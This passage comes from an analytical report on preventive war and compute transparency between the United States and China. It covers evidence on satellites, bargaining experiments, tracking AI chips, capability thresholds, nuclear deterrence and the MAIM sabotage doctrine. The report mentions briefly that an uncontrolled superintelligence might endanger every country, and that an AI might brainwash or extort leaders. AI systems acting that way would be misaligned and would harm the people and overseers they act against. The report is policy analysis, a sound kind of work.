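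This result supports the basic idea behind preventive war. It also weakens the claim that only hidden investments are dangerous, because a forecast based on observable information can capture only changes that a rival might also have foreseen. If threats always deterred visible growth, such forecasts should not predict attacks. So the result is more consistent with Fearon's model, or with versions of the hidden-investment model in which D cannot deter T.

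The forecasts may still differ greatly from what leaders expected at the time. A government in 1910, for example, might have known about programs that no dataset recorded. If a state was arming because it already expected a war, its forecast strength could rise shortly before the war without having caused it. The study cannot show whether disclosure would help, because it measures states' expected power rather than how openly they revealed it.

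### Reconnaissance satellites

Satellites provide the closest large-scale evidence about transparency. *Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) studied pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. It found that serious militarized disputes, meaning confrontations with high casualties, were significantly less likely if either the potential attacker or the potential target had reconnaissance satellites. The effect was especially strong when both did.

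Early and Gartzke attribute this mainly to satellites making surprise harder. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organization, they explain that most spying works only in secret, because a state that discovers a leak will close it, while a satellite works even when everyone knows it is there. An attacker who knows the other side is watching cannot count on a large surprise attack, and a state that expects to see an attack coming has less reason to strike first.

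Satellites also help an attacker find targets. Early and Gartzke argue that this need not lead to war, because an advantage that both sides know about tends to produce concessions instead. But if D secretly discovers one of T's weaknesses and reveals it to get a better deal, T will fix it, so D may prefer to save it for an attack. This suggests that disclosure is more dangerous when inspectors learn something that T does not know they have learned.

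The statistics have important limits because states that can afford satellites are unusual in other ways. Early and Gartzke control for differences in national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries, but states with satellites also tended to have nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed allies. For much of the period, the most important pair of states that both had satellites was the United States and the Soviet Union, which had many other reasons not to fight. Surprisingly, disputes were less likely when the potential attacker had satellites. Better warning for the defender cannot explain this, so either the diplomatic effect matters a great deal or satellite owners differ in some way the study does not measure.

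In January 2022, Early and Gartzke wrote in The Monkey Cage, a political science blog, that satellites had made it impossible for Russia to hide its buildup on the Ukrainian border. They thought President Vladimir Putin might hesitate because, without surprise, Russia would need a larger invasion. Russia invaded the next month. The invasion shows that losing the chance of surprise may not stop a government that has other reasons to fight, such as fear that its rival will be stronger later. But one war does not disprove a claim about averages, and Early and Gartzke had warned that satellites cannot show why a state is massing troops.

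The satellite evidence is therefore more relevant to the fear of surprise attack than to preventive war over a new capability. It also concerns information that states collect themselves, like the photographs that ended the missile gap scare, rather than information their rivals declare.

### How often fear of attack causes war

Preemptive wars seem to be very rare. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found that only three of the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 were preemptive: the First World War, China's intervention in the Korean War, and Israel's war with its neighbors in 1967. He suggests that leaders hold back partly because striking first is politically damaging.

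*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* reports a much higher figure because it also counts preventive wars and covers a somewhat different set of conflicts. It classifies 19 to 33 percent of 79 major wars between states since the Napoleonic Wars as preemptive or preventive, depending on the coding rules. Its best estimate is 29 percent, or about 23 wars. The share was 15 to 18 percent from 1815 to 1900 and 30 to 39 percent after 1945.

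If both counts are roughly right, preventive motives have contributed to many more wars than fear of imminent attack. But the estimates depend heavily on judgment, as their range shows. Attackers often claim self-defense, and a single war can involve both motives. The First World War is one of the three wars Reiter counts as preemptive, but it is also a standard example of preventive war.

The fear of surprise attack may be dangerous even though there have been few preemptive wars. States may have avoided such wars because they noticed the danger and protected their forces, as Wohlstetter and Schelling recommended. A count of wars also leaves out false alarms that ended safely. Nuclear weapons have existed for only part of the period, so the record contains little evidence about the situation that worried Schelling most.

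Fear might even prevent some conflicts. In *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Trager (2024) models nuclear-armed states and calls their relationship unstable if either has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. In the model, instability makes conventional war much less likely. A plausible reason is that both sides are more careful about starting a conventional war when it could lead to a nuclear first strike.

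This result is theoretical, like the earlier finding that fear sometimes makes states more cautious. It does not show that governments should try to make their rivals afraid of a first strike. A policy that prevents many conventional wars could still be bad if it makes nuclear war slightly more likely.

### Bargaining in the laboratory

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can assign people to different conditions and observe those who keep the peace as well as those who fight. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) tested Fearon's model of preventive war with 72 students. In each pair, one player offered the other a share of a prize worth 1. If the second player refused, both lost 0.2 and a lottery gave the whole prize to one of them for the rest of the game.

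Everyone knew that the player making the offers had a 30 percent chance of winning the lottery in the first round and a 70 percent chance from the second round on. After each round, the game had a 30 percent chance of continuing for half of the students and a 70 percent chance for the others. Fearon's model predicts that the player receiving the offers, whose chance of winning falls after the first round, will accept a good first-round offer if the game will probably end soon, but will always fight if it will probably continue.

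The second time through the experiment, when the students had some practice, they refused 51 percent of first offers in the shorter game and 63 percent in the longer one. The difference, based on 396 pairings, is suggestive but not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08). Players nearly always refused offers of less than half the prize in both games. Without those offers, the refusal rates are 45 and 61 percent, and the difference is statistically significant. It is more significant still for offers of at least 0.7.

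The students therefore moved in the direction the theory predicts, but did not follow it closely. The model predicts no fighting in the shorter game, yet half of the first offers led to it. One reason is that players offered too little. They should have offered 0.73, but averaged only 0.56 the first time and 0.63 the second. The increase suggests that they might have come closer to the prediction with more practice, though real leaders do not get to practice such offers repeatedly.

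Besides making the future matter more, the longer game in the experiment reduced the share of the prize that fighting destroyed. The shorter game lasted 1.4 rounds on average and the longer one 3.3, but the cost of fighting was the same in both. Fighting therefore destroyed about 28 percent of the expected prize in the shorter game and only 12 percent in the longer one. This is part of Fearon's argument, since the damage from a war matters less when its benefits last. But students may have fought more in the longer game because fighting destroyed less of the prize, rather than because they feared the shift in power.

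*Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) reports an experiment based on a different model, in which open conflict changes the two sides' future positions in a way that a settlement does not. In this study and the previous one, as the models predict, subjects became more likely to choose risky conflict when the future mattered more.

Fear of attack has also produced aggression in the laboratory. In *Preemptive Strike* (2013), Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi let players press a button that cost them a little, cost the other player much more and prevented the other from striking back. Players attacked more often when the other player could also attack than when only they could. Attacking a peaceful opponent brought no profit in either case, so the difference suggests fear rather than greed or spite. Abbink and de Haan (2014) designed their first-strike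 game to study the same kind of danger.

These games test whether shifts in power or fear can cause conflict when both players know the rules and payoffs. They do not test whether disclosure would help, because neither player has a hidden program to reveal. A more direct experiment would let one player invest in secret and vary the chance that the other finds out. Debs and Monteiro's model predicts that players would invest more often as detection improved, then stop once detection was good enough to deter them. If real players instead became steadily more cautious as detection improved, partial transparency would be more useful than the theory implies.

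## What a declaration of AI compute reveals and leaves hidden

A compute declaration would give D only partial transparency. D may want to know how many AI chips T has, where they are, what T uses them for, and how capable the resulting systems are. These facts enter the models in different places:

| What D wants to know | Why it matters in the models | What a declaration would add |
|---|---|---|
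| How many chips T has | T's present strength and how fast it is growing | A figure that D can partly check |
| Where they are | D's ability to check the figure, and the cost and likely success of an attack | A list of sites |
| What T uses them for | Whether T has made the investment that D fears | A statement that D cannot check from the list |
| How capable the systems are | The size of the shift in power, E | Very little |

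A count can therefore reveal a dangerous investment only if D fears the data centers themselves, rather than a military project inside them.

### Counting and finding the chips

D can estimate how many chips exist in the world without T's help. In its *Methodology* for chip sales, the research group Epoch AI estimates the chipmaker Nvidia's sales from its reported revenue and chip prices, then compares the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 7 million chips of its two main recent generations through October 2025. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total above 15 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

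Working out which country has the chips is harder. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI, in its *Data Insights*, considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At Epoch AI's rule of thumb of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networking, $3 billion would fill a data center of about 115 megawatts (MW). A government would have reason to leave smuggled chips out of a declaration, and it might not know where private companies had installed them.

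Large data centers are easier to find than loose chips because satellite images show their rows of cooling units, backup generators and electrical substation, which together distinguish them from warehouses and factories. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centers describes how analysts count and measure the cooling fans to estimate how much heat a building can remove, and therefore how much power its computers can use. About 80 percent of these power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

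Epoch AI has followed a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia in this way. Its timeline, *Huawei Horinger*, begins with land clearing in October 2023. One building was running by June 2025, and two more started up between March and August 2026, when streaks of color in the images showed that their fans were turning. The site's estimated computing power rose from 19,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI used commercial images and public documents, so a government with its own satellites and spies can presumably do at least as well.

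The group's coverage is much less complete. On December 3, 2026, it estimated that its database contained 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. Some of the gap exists because the group deliberately leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024. But it also misses many sites smaller than 100 MW, and some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling equipment outside. D would therefore learn most from a declaration that listed small sites, which are also the easiest for T to omit.

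The two states would also have to agree on a unit. The Huawei site has 170 MW of power for its computers, about 18 percent as much as Colossus 2, a SpaceX data center in Tennessee. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts its computing capacity at only 7 percent of Colossus 2's, because Huawei's chips do less computing with the same power. The Chinese site would look two and a half times as large relative to the American one if the states declared megawatts instead of computing capacity.

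### Who controls the chips and what they do

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains different views of how much D can learn from outside. Sarah Kreps argues that tracking compute and energy use would let states signal both their capabilities and their restraint without intrusive inspection. Miles Brundage agrees that compute is fairly easy to track, since only a few companies can make advanced chips and large data centers are conspicuous. But he argues that even knowing exactly where the hardware is would not be enough for stability.

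A state may control chips outside its borders. Brundage cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese companies had flown suitcases of hard drives abroad to get around American restrictions on chips. Suppose T has 100 units of compute at home, rents out 20 of them to foreign companies, and rents 40 more abroad for its own use. It could honestly declare 100 if the rule was to count chips on its territory, or 120 if the rule was to count chips it could use. Counting by owner would also give 100 if T owned all the chips at home, but it would not show who was using them. For example, Epoch AI lists SpaceX's AI division as the owner of the Colossus 1 data center, but Anthropic as its user.

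How the chips are used is even harder to establish. Brundage doubts that signals visible from outside could show, on their own, whether a data center is doing civilian or military work. The cooling fans run in either case, a site can run many jobs at once, and the contracts that determine who uses it are often secret. A national total also reveals little about use. According to Epoch AI, much of the world's AI compute goes to users other than the leading AI companies. Smaller developers probably use some of it, and some goes to fields such as biology, robotics and recommending products or videos.

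Brundage's remaining objection is that better training algorithms get more out of the same chips, so two states with equal compute can have unequal systems. A state could also steal a finished system instead of training its own. Brundage thinks leading companies are far from ready to stop a sophisticated state from doing this, and that the thief would be limited mainly by its compute for adapting and running the system. If T stole a system, a count of T's chips would help D estimate how many copies T could run, but would not reveal that T had it.

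D can therefore have a strong signal that T has built a data center but a weak signal of what T does there. Suppose D finds 95 percent of T's large data centers and recognizes one in five of the military projects at those sites, so that it detects 19 percent of all military projects. With the other numbers from the baseline example, the probability of war is 72 percent. If T declared every site, D would still detect only 20 percent of the projects, and the probability of war would fall by less than a percentage point. This assumes that the declaration would not also make T's facilities easier to attack.

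D also has less time to react to a change of use than to new construction. The largest data centers take nearly two years to go from empty land to operation, which gives D a chance to respond before they are ready. T could switch an existing data center to a military project much faster. The project might also cost T little more than the lost revenue from paying customers. If this lowered the cost of investing, k, from 0.1 to 0.02, D would have to detect 95 percent of projects rather than 75 percent to deter T.

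Brundage suggests two ways to learn more about how T uses its compute. Special hardware could confirm that T was following certain rules without revealing the rest of its work. T could also document what each part of its computing capacity had been doing. A chip can perform only so many calculations per second, so inspectors could compare the documented work with the most that T's chips could have done. Brundage calls the unexplained remainder "dark compute" and suggests that an agreement could limit it to an acceptable level. Both methods would require T to let outsiders check its hardware or records, which brings back the transparency-security tradeoff. They would also work only for chips that D knew about.

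### How quickly a declaration goes out of date

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold. In November, Epoch AI estimated that total computing capacity, including older chips, had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6-fold. A declaration of peak computing power would therefore miss much of the growth in what the chips can do.

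The largest data centers are growing at a similar pace. Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Colossus 2 had the most power in September 2026, at an estimated 946 MW. Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site had overtaken it by early November with 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

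If a quantity grows by a factor of g each year, a declaration that is t years old shows only 1/gᵗ of the current amount. Suppose T publishes figures once a year, they are perfectly accurate on that day, and T grows at the rates that Epoch AI reports. The true amounts, as multiples of the declared ones, would then be:

| | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing capacity | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
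| Capacity to run agents | 1.5 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Power of the largest site | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Computing capacity of the largest site | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 |

Just before the next declaration, the published figures would equal 38 percent of T's total computing capacity and 22 percent of its capacity to run agents. To keep both figures above 80 percent of the true amounts, T would have to update the figure for total capacity a little more often than every three months and the figure for agent capacity about every seven weeks.

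After four months, the declared total would be too low by a factor of 1.4, about the margin of error for Epoch AI's estimates of single sites. From then on, D might learn more from new satellite images than from the declaration. Individual sites can change faster. A figure for the Huawei site that was correct in early March 2026 would have been too low by a factor of four by mid-August.

D could adjust an old declaration for the growth it expected, but unexpected growth could still mislead it. If T's capacity might grow anywhere from 2-fold to 3.5-fold in a year, the highest possible total at the end of the year is 75 percent larger than the lowest. T could narrow this range by also declaring the data centers it is building, because construction has usually begun on large sites that will open within a year.

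Growth also weakens any percentage limit on dark compute. Suppose an agreement lets T leave 5 percent of its capacity unexplained. After a year at these rates, that 5 percent would equal 13 percent of T's original computing capacity and could run as many agents as 23 percent of T's original chips could at the start of the year. T could therefore hide a larger project each year without breaking the agreement. This would be especially serious if strategic value rose abruptly at some level of capability.

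### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but the arrangements they announced in September 2026 do not include disclosure of compute. Their leaders had agreed in May to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to a Chinese Foreign Ministry statement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the first talks took place shortly before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September.

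After that summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named for Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

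US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on November 10, before the leaders met again in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of them, ChinaTechNews.com reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

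The incident channel addresses the false alarms that worried Schelling. If one of T's AI systems broke into D's networks by accident, a quick warning might keep D from treating it as the start of an attack. The warning would not reduce D's fear that T will be much stronger next year. Exchanging testing methods could help each side measure its own systems' capabilities, but neither would have to share the results. Brundage had proposed measures closer to disclosure, including advance notice of major model releases and reciprocal visits to AI research facilities, but the September announcements included neither.

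## A sudden jump in strategic value near a capability threshold

If T's computing capacity grows by a similar factor each year, D can track it fairly well even from old declarations. But its value to T in a dispute might rise less evenly. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which strategic value would rise abruptly. Near such a threshold, an ordinary addition of chips could have an effect like that of gaining a foothold across a river in Fearon's work on territory, where a small gain causes a jump in military strength.

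### How steady growth could produce a jump

AI could cause a jump by speeding up AI research. Suppose AI takes over part of the research and does it so fast that this part takes almost no time. The work that remains then sets the pace:

| Share of the research that AI does | Speed of research compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 times |
| 80 percent | 5 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times |
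| 95 percent | 20 times |
| 99 percent | 100 times |

If AI's share of research work rises steadily, the speedup is modest for a long time and then becomes enormous near full automation. Work that AI can't speed up could prevent this jump. If a tenth of the work is waiting for experiments on scarce chips, research can never go more than ten times as fast, however capable the AI is.

Faster research also improves the AI that does the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Progress accelerates by itself only if each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months and each later one takes 30 percent less time than the one before. The first four then take 30 months and the next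 four take 7. If each took 30 percent more time instead, the first four would take about 6 years and the next four almost 18.

A jump could also come from a military use that works only above some level of capability. If D relies on ten missile submarines, T has to find all ten to disarm it. If T has an 80 percent chance of finding each one, and the searches are independent, it has an 11 percent chance of finding them all. That rises to 35 percent when the chance per submarine is 90 percent, and to 90 percent when it is 99 percent. The improvement from 90 to 99 percent might look minor in a test of T's sensors, but it could leave D without a deterrent.

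### The case for a jump

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent people at most mental tasks, to lead quickly to systems far beyond human ability if AI can improve its own software, design better chips and help produce them in large numbers. These systems could also copy themselves. In a 2023 survey they cite, more than half of the experts thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

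Such a lead might be a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to let a state dominate the others. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang discuss this danger in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They and other writers worry that AI could neutralize a rival's nuclear deterrent, either by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by creating an impenetrable missile defense.

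The best-known measure of the pace of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the system is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50 percent. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

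A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year, while Epoch AI estimates that the world's total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If the trend continued for another year, 27 hours would become about 270, or almost seven weeks of full-time work. This growth is very fast but regular, so it does not show that a jump is coming. A jump would require the trend to speed up, or tasks of some length to matter much more than slightly shorter ones.

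Evidence suggests that the trend is speeding up. METR studied internal data at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was below 4 percent even in their most aggressive forecast. They now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, a company will probably be able to replace all its human researchers with AI in 2027.

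Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Davidson concludes only that a doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of compute would prevent AI from accelerating research at all. The shortage could still limit acceleration later. Davidson therefore became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence.

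### Why fast progress might not mean a jump

METR's tasks are easier to specify and score than most real work. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the human completion times are closer to a new hire's than to an experienced employee's. The November update added tasks that depend more on judgment. In one, AI models designed new evaluations for METR, but its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to study next is a large part of research, so weak judgment could keep AI's share of the work below the level at which research speeds up sharply.

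Evidence from workplaces points the same way. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 would mean a delay of about 18 months if real work followed the same trend as METR's tasks, but Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

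Fearon raises a different objection in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Even if AGI produced a brilliant design for a drone swarm, a state would still have to build factories, work out production processes, train its forces and settle thousands of small decisions among people with different goals and different knowledge of the problem. A jump in AI ability could therefore lead to a slower rise in military power. This would help D, because slow shifts leave more time for bargaining. Fearon suspects that the greatest military benefit might go to whichever state used AI to make its arms industry far more efficient, and that doing so would depend more on the state's politics and organizations than on its AI.

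The delay would be shorter for attacks that consist mostly of software. Fearon accepts that a state with much better AI might be able to disable an opponent's command networks while protecting its own, which could make its conventional forces far more effective for a time.

### Would a jump end nuclear deterrence?

Even a large military advantage might not let T dominate a D that has nuclear weapons. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and 2 percent of China's, but is quite safe from invasion because of its nuclear forces. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. In such a crisis, how much each side cares about the stakes matters at least as much as its conventional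 strength.

To escape this situation, T would need either a first strike that destroyed all of D's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defense against them. In a first strike, T would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time, which would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together beforehand. If there were 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9 percent of the time, all of them would work only 37 percent of the time. D could lower the odds further by using decoys and by moving its forces according to coin tosses, which no AI could predict.

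A perfect missile defense would not stop bombs delivered by other means. D could smuggle small bombs into T's cities or send them underwater. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defenses. Fearon adds that if AI made the oceans transparent, states could put missile submarines in lakes such as Superior and Baikal, beyond the reach of enemy ships.

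Fearon's argument implies that E stays small even if AI improves abruptly, because T's war payoff against a nuclear-armed D would not rise much. It also implies that c stays large. But in Fearon's theory of preventive war, D might fight even without fearing conquest, to avoid a much worse peace. According to the chapter, D could use nuclear threats to resist coercion over its vital interests. AI could still help T win lesser disputes or seize marginal territory, but D would have little reason to risk nuclear war to prevent that.

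Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, although he considers this fanciful. He also accepts that AI might improve a state's chances in a first strike until its rival adapted. He thinks a planned nuclear attack would be unlikely even then, and worries more about mutual fear during a crisis.

Rendall and colleagues reply that a danger that is hard to imagine, as viruses were before modern medicine, is not necessarily improbable. They suggest that speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a good reason not to treat the danger as impossible, but it gives a government no way to estimate the probability, which it needs to do when deciding whether to attack.

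### How long a lead would last

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, do not expect one country to stay far ahead. They assume the major powers will reach important milestones at nearly the same time, and they see China's progress despite American export controls as support for this. They also think a leading country would be unsure how large its advantage was or how long it would last, so it would have less incentive to try to overturn the international order.

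A short lead would also weaken D's motive for preventive war. In the two-period example, D loses E = 0.4 if T is stronger throughout the second period. If D caught up halfway through that period, it would lose only 0.2, which is no more than the cost of preventive war. Theft could shorten the lead. Lifland and colleagues think if an American company soon built AI able to replace its researchers, China could probably steal the instructions for training it and perhaps the finished system.

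But even a lead of a few months could have large effects. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, a state's three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at the old pace.

Vaynman and Volpe also assume that other governments will notice breakthroughs because commercial companies publicize them. This assumption looks weaker after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Leading companies also have unreleased models more capable than their public ones. D might therefore not learn of T's lead until T had begun to use it.

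### When a possible jump makes an attack worthwhile

Because there are arguments on both sides, D can only estimate the probability that T will cross the threshold in the next period. Call this estimate h. As in the earlier example of a T that may or may not grow, E is 0.4 if T crosses the threshold and 0 if it does not. Suppose also that a war would keep T from crossing.

D then attacks when the expected shift is larger than the cost of preventive war:

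0.4h > 0.2, or h > 0.5.

Disclosure can move h across this cutoff in either direction. Suppose D starts with h = 0.3 and does not attack. T then declares several large data centers that D had missed, which raises h to 0.6 and gives D a motive to attack.

Suppose h starts at 0.6 because D has believed boasts about T's progress. If a verified declaration then lowers h to 0.3 by showing that T has much less compute than D thought, D no longer has a motive to attack. A declaration that raised h from 0.1 to 0.4 would alarm D but not make it attack, and one that lowered h from 0.9 to 0.6 would reassure D but not enough to keep the peace.

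The reaction to METR's report on Anthropic shows how much new information can change such estimates. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters working with Lifland, had given a 50 percent chance that AI able to replace a company's researchers would arrive before 2029. After the report, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027, and they cite the report as the largest single reason. Better information about AI progress can therefore raise h, although this example involves forecasters, not a government considering war.

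The general cutoff is c/E, so it depends on how much D would lose if T crossed the threshold and how much it would lose in a war:

| | E if T crosses | c | D attacks if h is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| D catches up halfway through the next period | 0.2 | 0.2 | Never attacks |
| T's advantage lasts forever | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| T's advantage lasts forever and war is much costlier | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

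The two rows with a lasting advantage assume that a war would stop T permanently and that T offers nothing extra to keep the peace. They show why the dispute over decisive strategic advantage matters. A 10 percent chance of a jump is enough to justify an attack if D thinks a lead would be permanent and c would be small, but even a certain jump would not justify one if Fearon is right that E would stay small and c large between nuclear powers.

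This calculation depends on what D's leaders believe. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for stability than how close it actually is or what it would do. He advises a government that leads the race not to oversell AI's military potential to a nervous rival, but notes that companies have strong incentives to oversell it because that attracts investment. Their claims could keep h high even if T's official figures were modest.

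### When nobody knows where the threshold is

An exact count of T's chips is most useful if D knows how much compute the threshold requires. Suppose D thinks T is equally likely to have 1.0 or 1.3 units of compute. T's capacity will grow 2.6-fold over the next year, to either 2.6 or 3.38 units. If both states know that the threshold is 3 units, h is 0.5 before disclosure and either 0 or 1 after an accurate declaration.

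If neither state knows where the threshold is, the same declaration reveals much less. Suppose D believes only that the threshold lies within some range, and that each doubling of compute within the range is equally likely to contain it:

| What D believes about the threshold | h before disclosure | h if T declares 1.0 units | h if T declares 1.3 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is at 3 units | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
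| It is between 2 and 4 units | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| It is between 2 and 20 units | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.23 |

With the middle belief, disclosure still determines whether D attacks, but D can easily be wrong. If T declares 1.0 units and D keeps the peace, there is a 38 percent chance that T will cross the threshold. If T declares 1.3 units and D attacks, there is a 24 percent chance that T would not have crossed it. With the widest range, h stays well below the cutoff of 0.5 whichever figure T declares.

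D may eventually attack even if it is very uncertain where the threshold lies. Suppose T declares 1.0 units, then grows 2.6-fold every year and reports its capacity honestly. D believes the threshold is between 2 and 20 units, so h starts at 0.11. If T has not crossed the threshold after a year, D can rule out everything up to 2.6 units, but T's next year of growth will cover a large part of the remaining range, and h rises to 0.47. A year later it is 0.88. D would attack in the third year, even though T had reported honestly and grown exactly as fast as D expected. After two years without a crossing, D might instead decide that the threshold is higher than 20 units, which would lower h.

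Better algorithms can also lower the threshold. If it is 3 units today but new methods reduce it to 2 within a year, a T that grows from 1.0 to 2.6 units in that time will cross it. D would have expected T to fall short, even if D knew T's exact chip count and today's exact threshold.

D could try to estimate the threshold from what AI systems can do, but these measurements are imprecise too. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR estimated one model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. D may therefore know how fast T is approaching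 a threshold but not how close T is to it.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon are not equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A smooth trend in time horizons could therefore include stretches that were unusually hard or easy.

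T may not know how close it is to the threshold either. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR found that much of the important evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain. In Fearon's account of information problems, two states could agree on the odds if they honestly shared what they knew, but here they could share everything and still not know h. T also could not promise to stop just short of the threshold. If the threshold lies between 2 and 20 units, the highest limit sure to keep T below it is 2 units, which a T that starts at 1.0 would reach in about nine months.

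## Would a state attack a rival's AI development?

If T cannot promise to stop short of a capability threshold, D might use or threaten force to stop T. Strategists disagree about whether such a threat would keep the peace or lead to war.

### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will sabotage any AI project that might let a rival dominate them. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the threat of retaliation that discourages nuclear attacks. In their view, D would feel threatened by T's project because T could use a superintelligence it controlled to dominate D, and a superintelligence that T lost control of might endanger every country. T should therefore expect D to disable the project before T can finish it, so T has little reason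 to begin.

MAIM is close to Debs and Monteiro's result that T will not make an investment that D can see and would attack, but it differs in how much an attack would harm D. A full war between nuclear powers could harm D more than T's rise would, so T might not believe a threat of war. Sabotaging T's project would do D much less harm, as long as it did not lead to war. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that starts with spying and rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centers to wider hostilities. They think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary.

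They believe that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, but that governments have to work to keep it stable. They argue that each side should know the steps on the escalation ladder, so that it does not mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war. They also argue that governments should put large data centers far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses.

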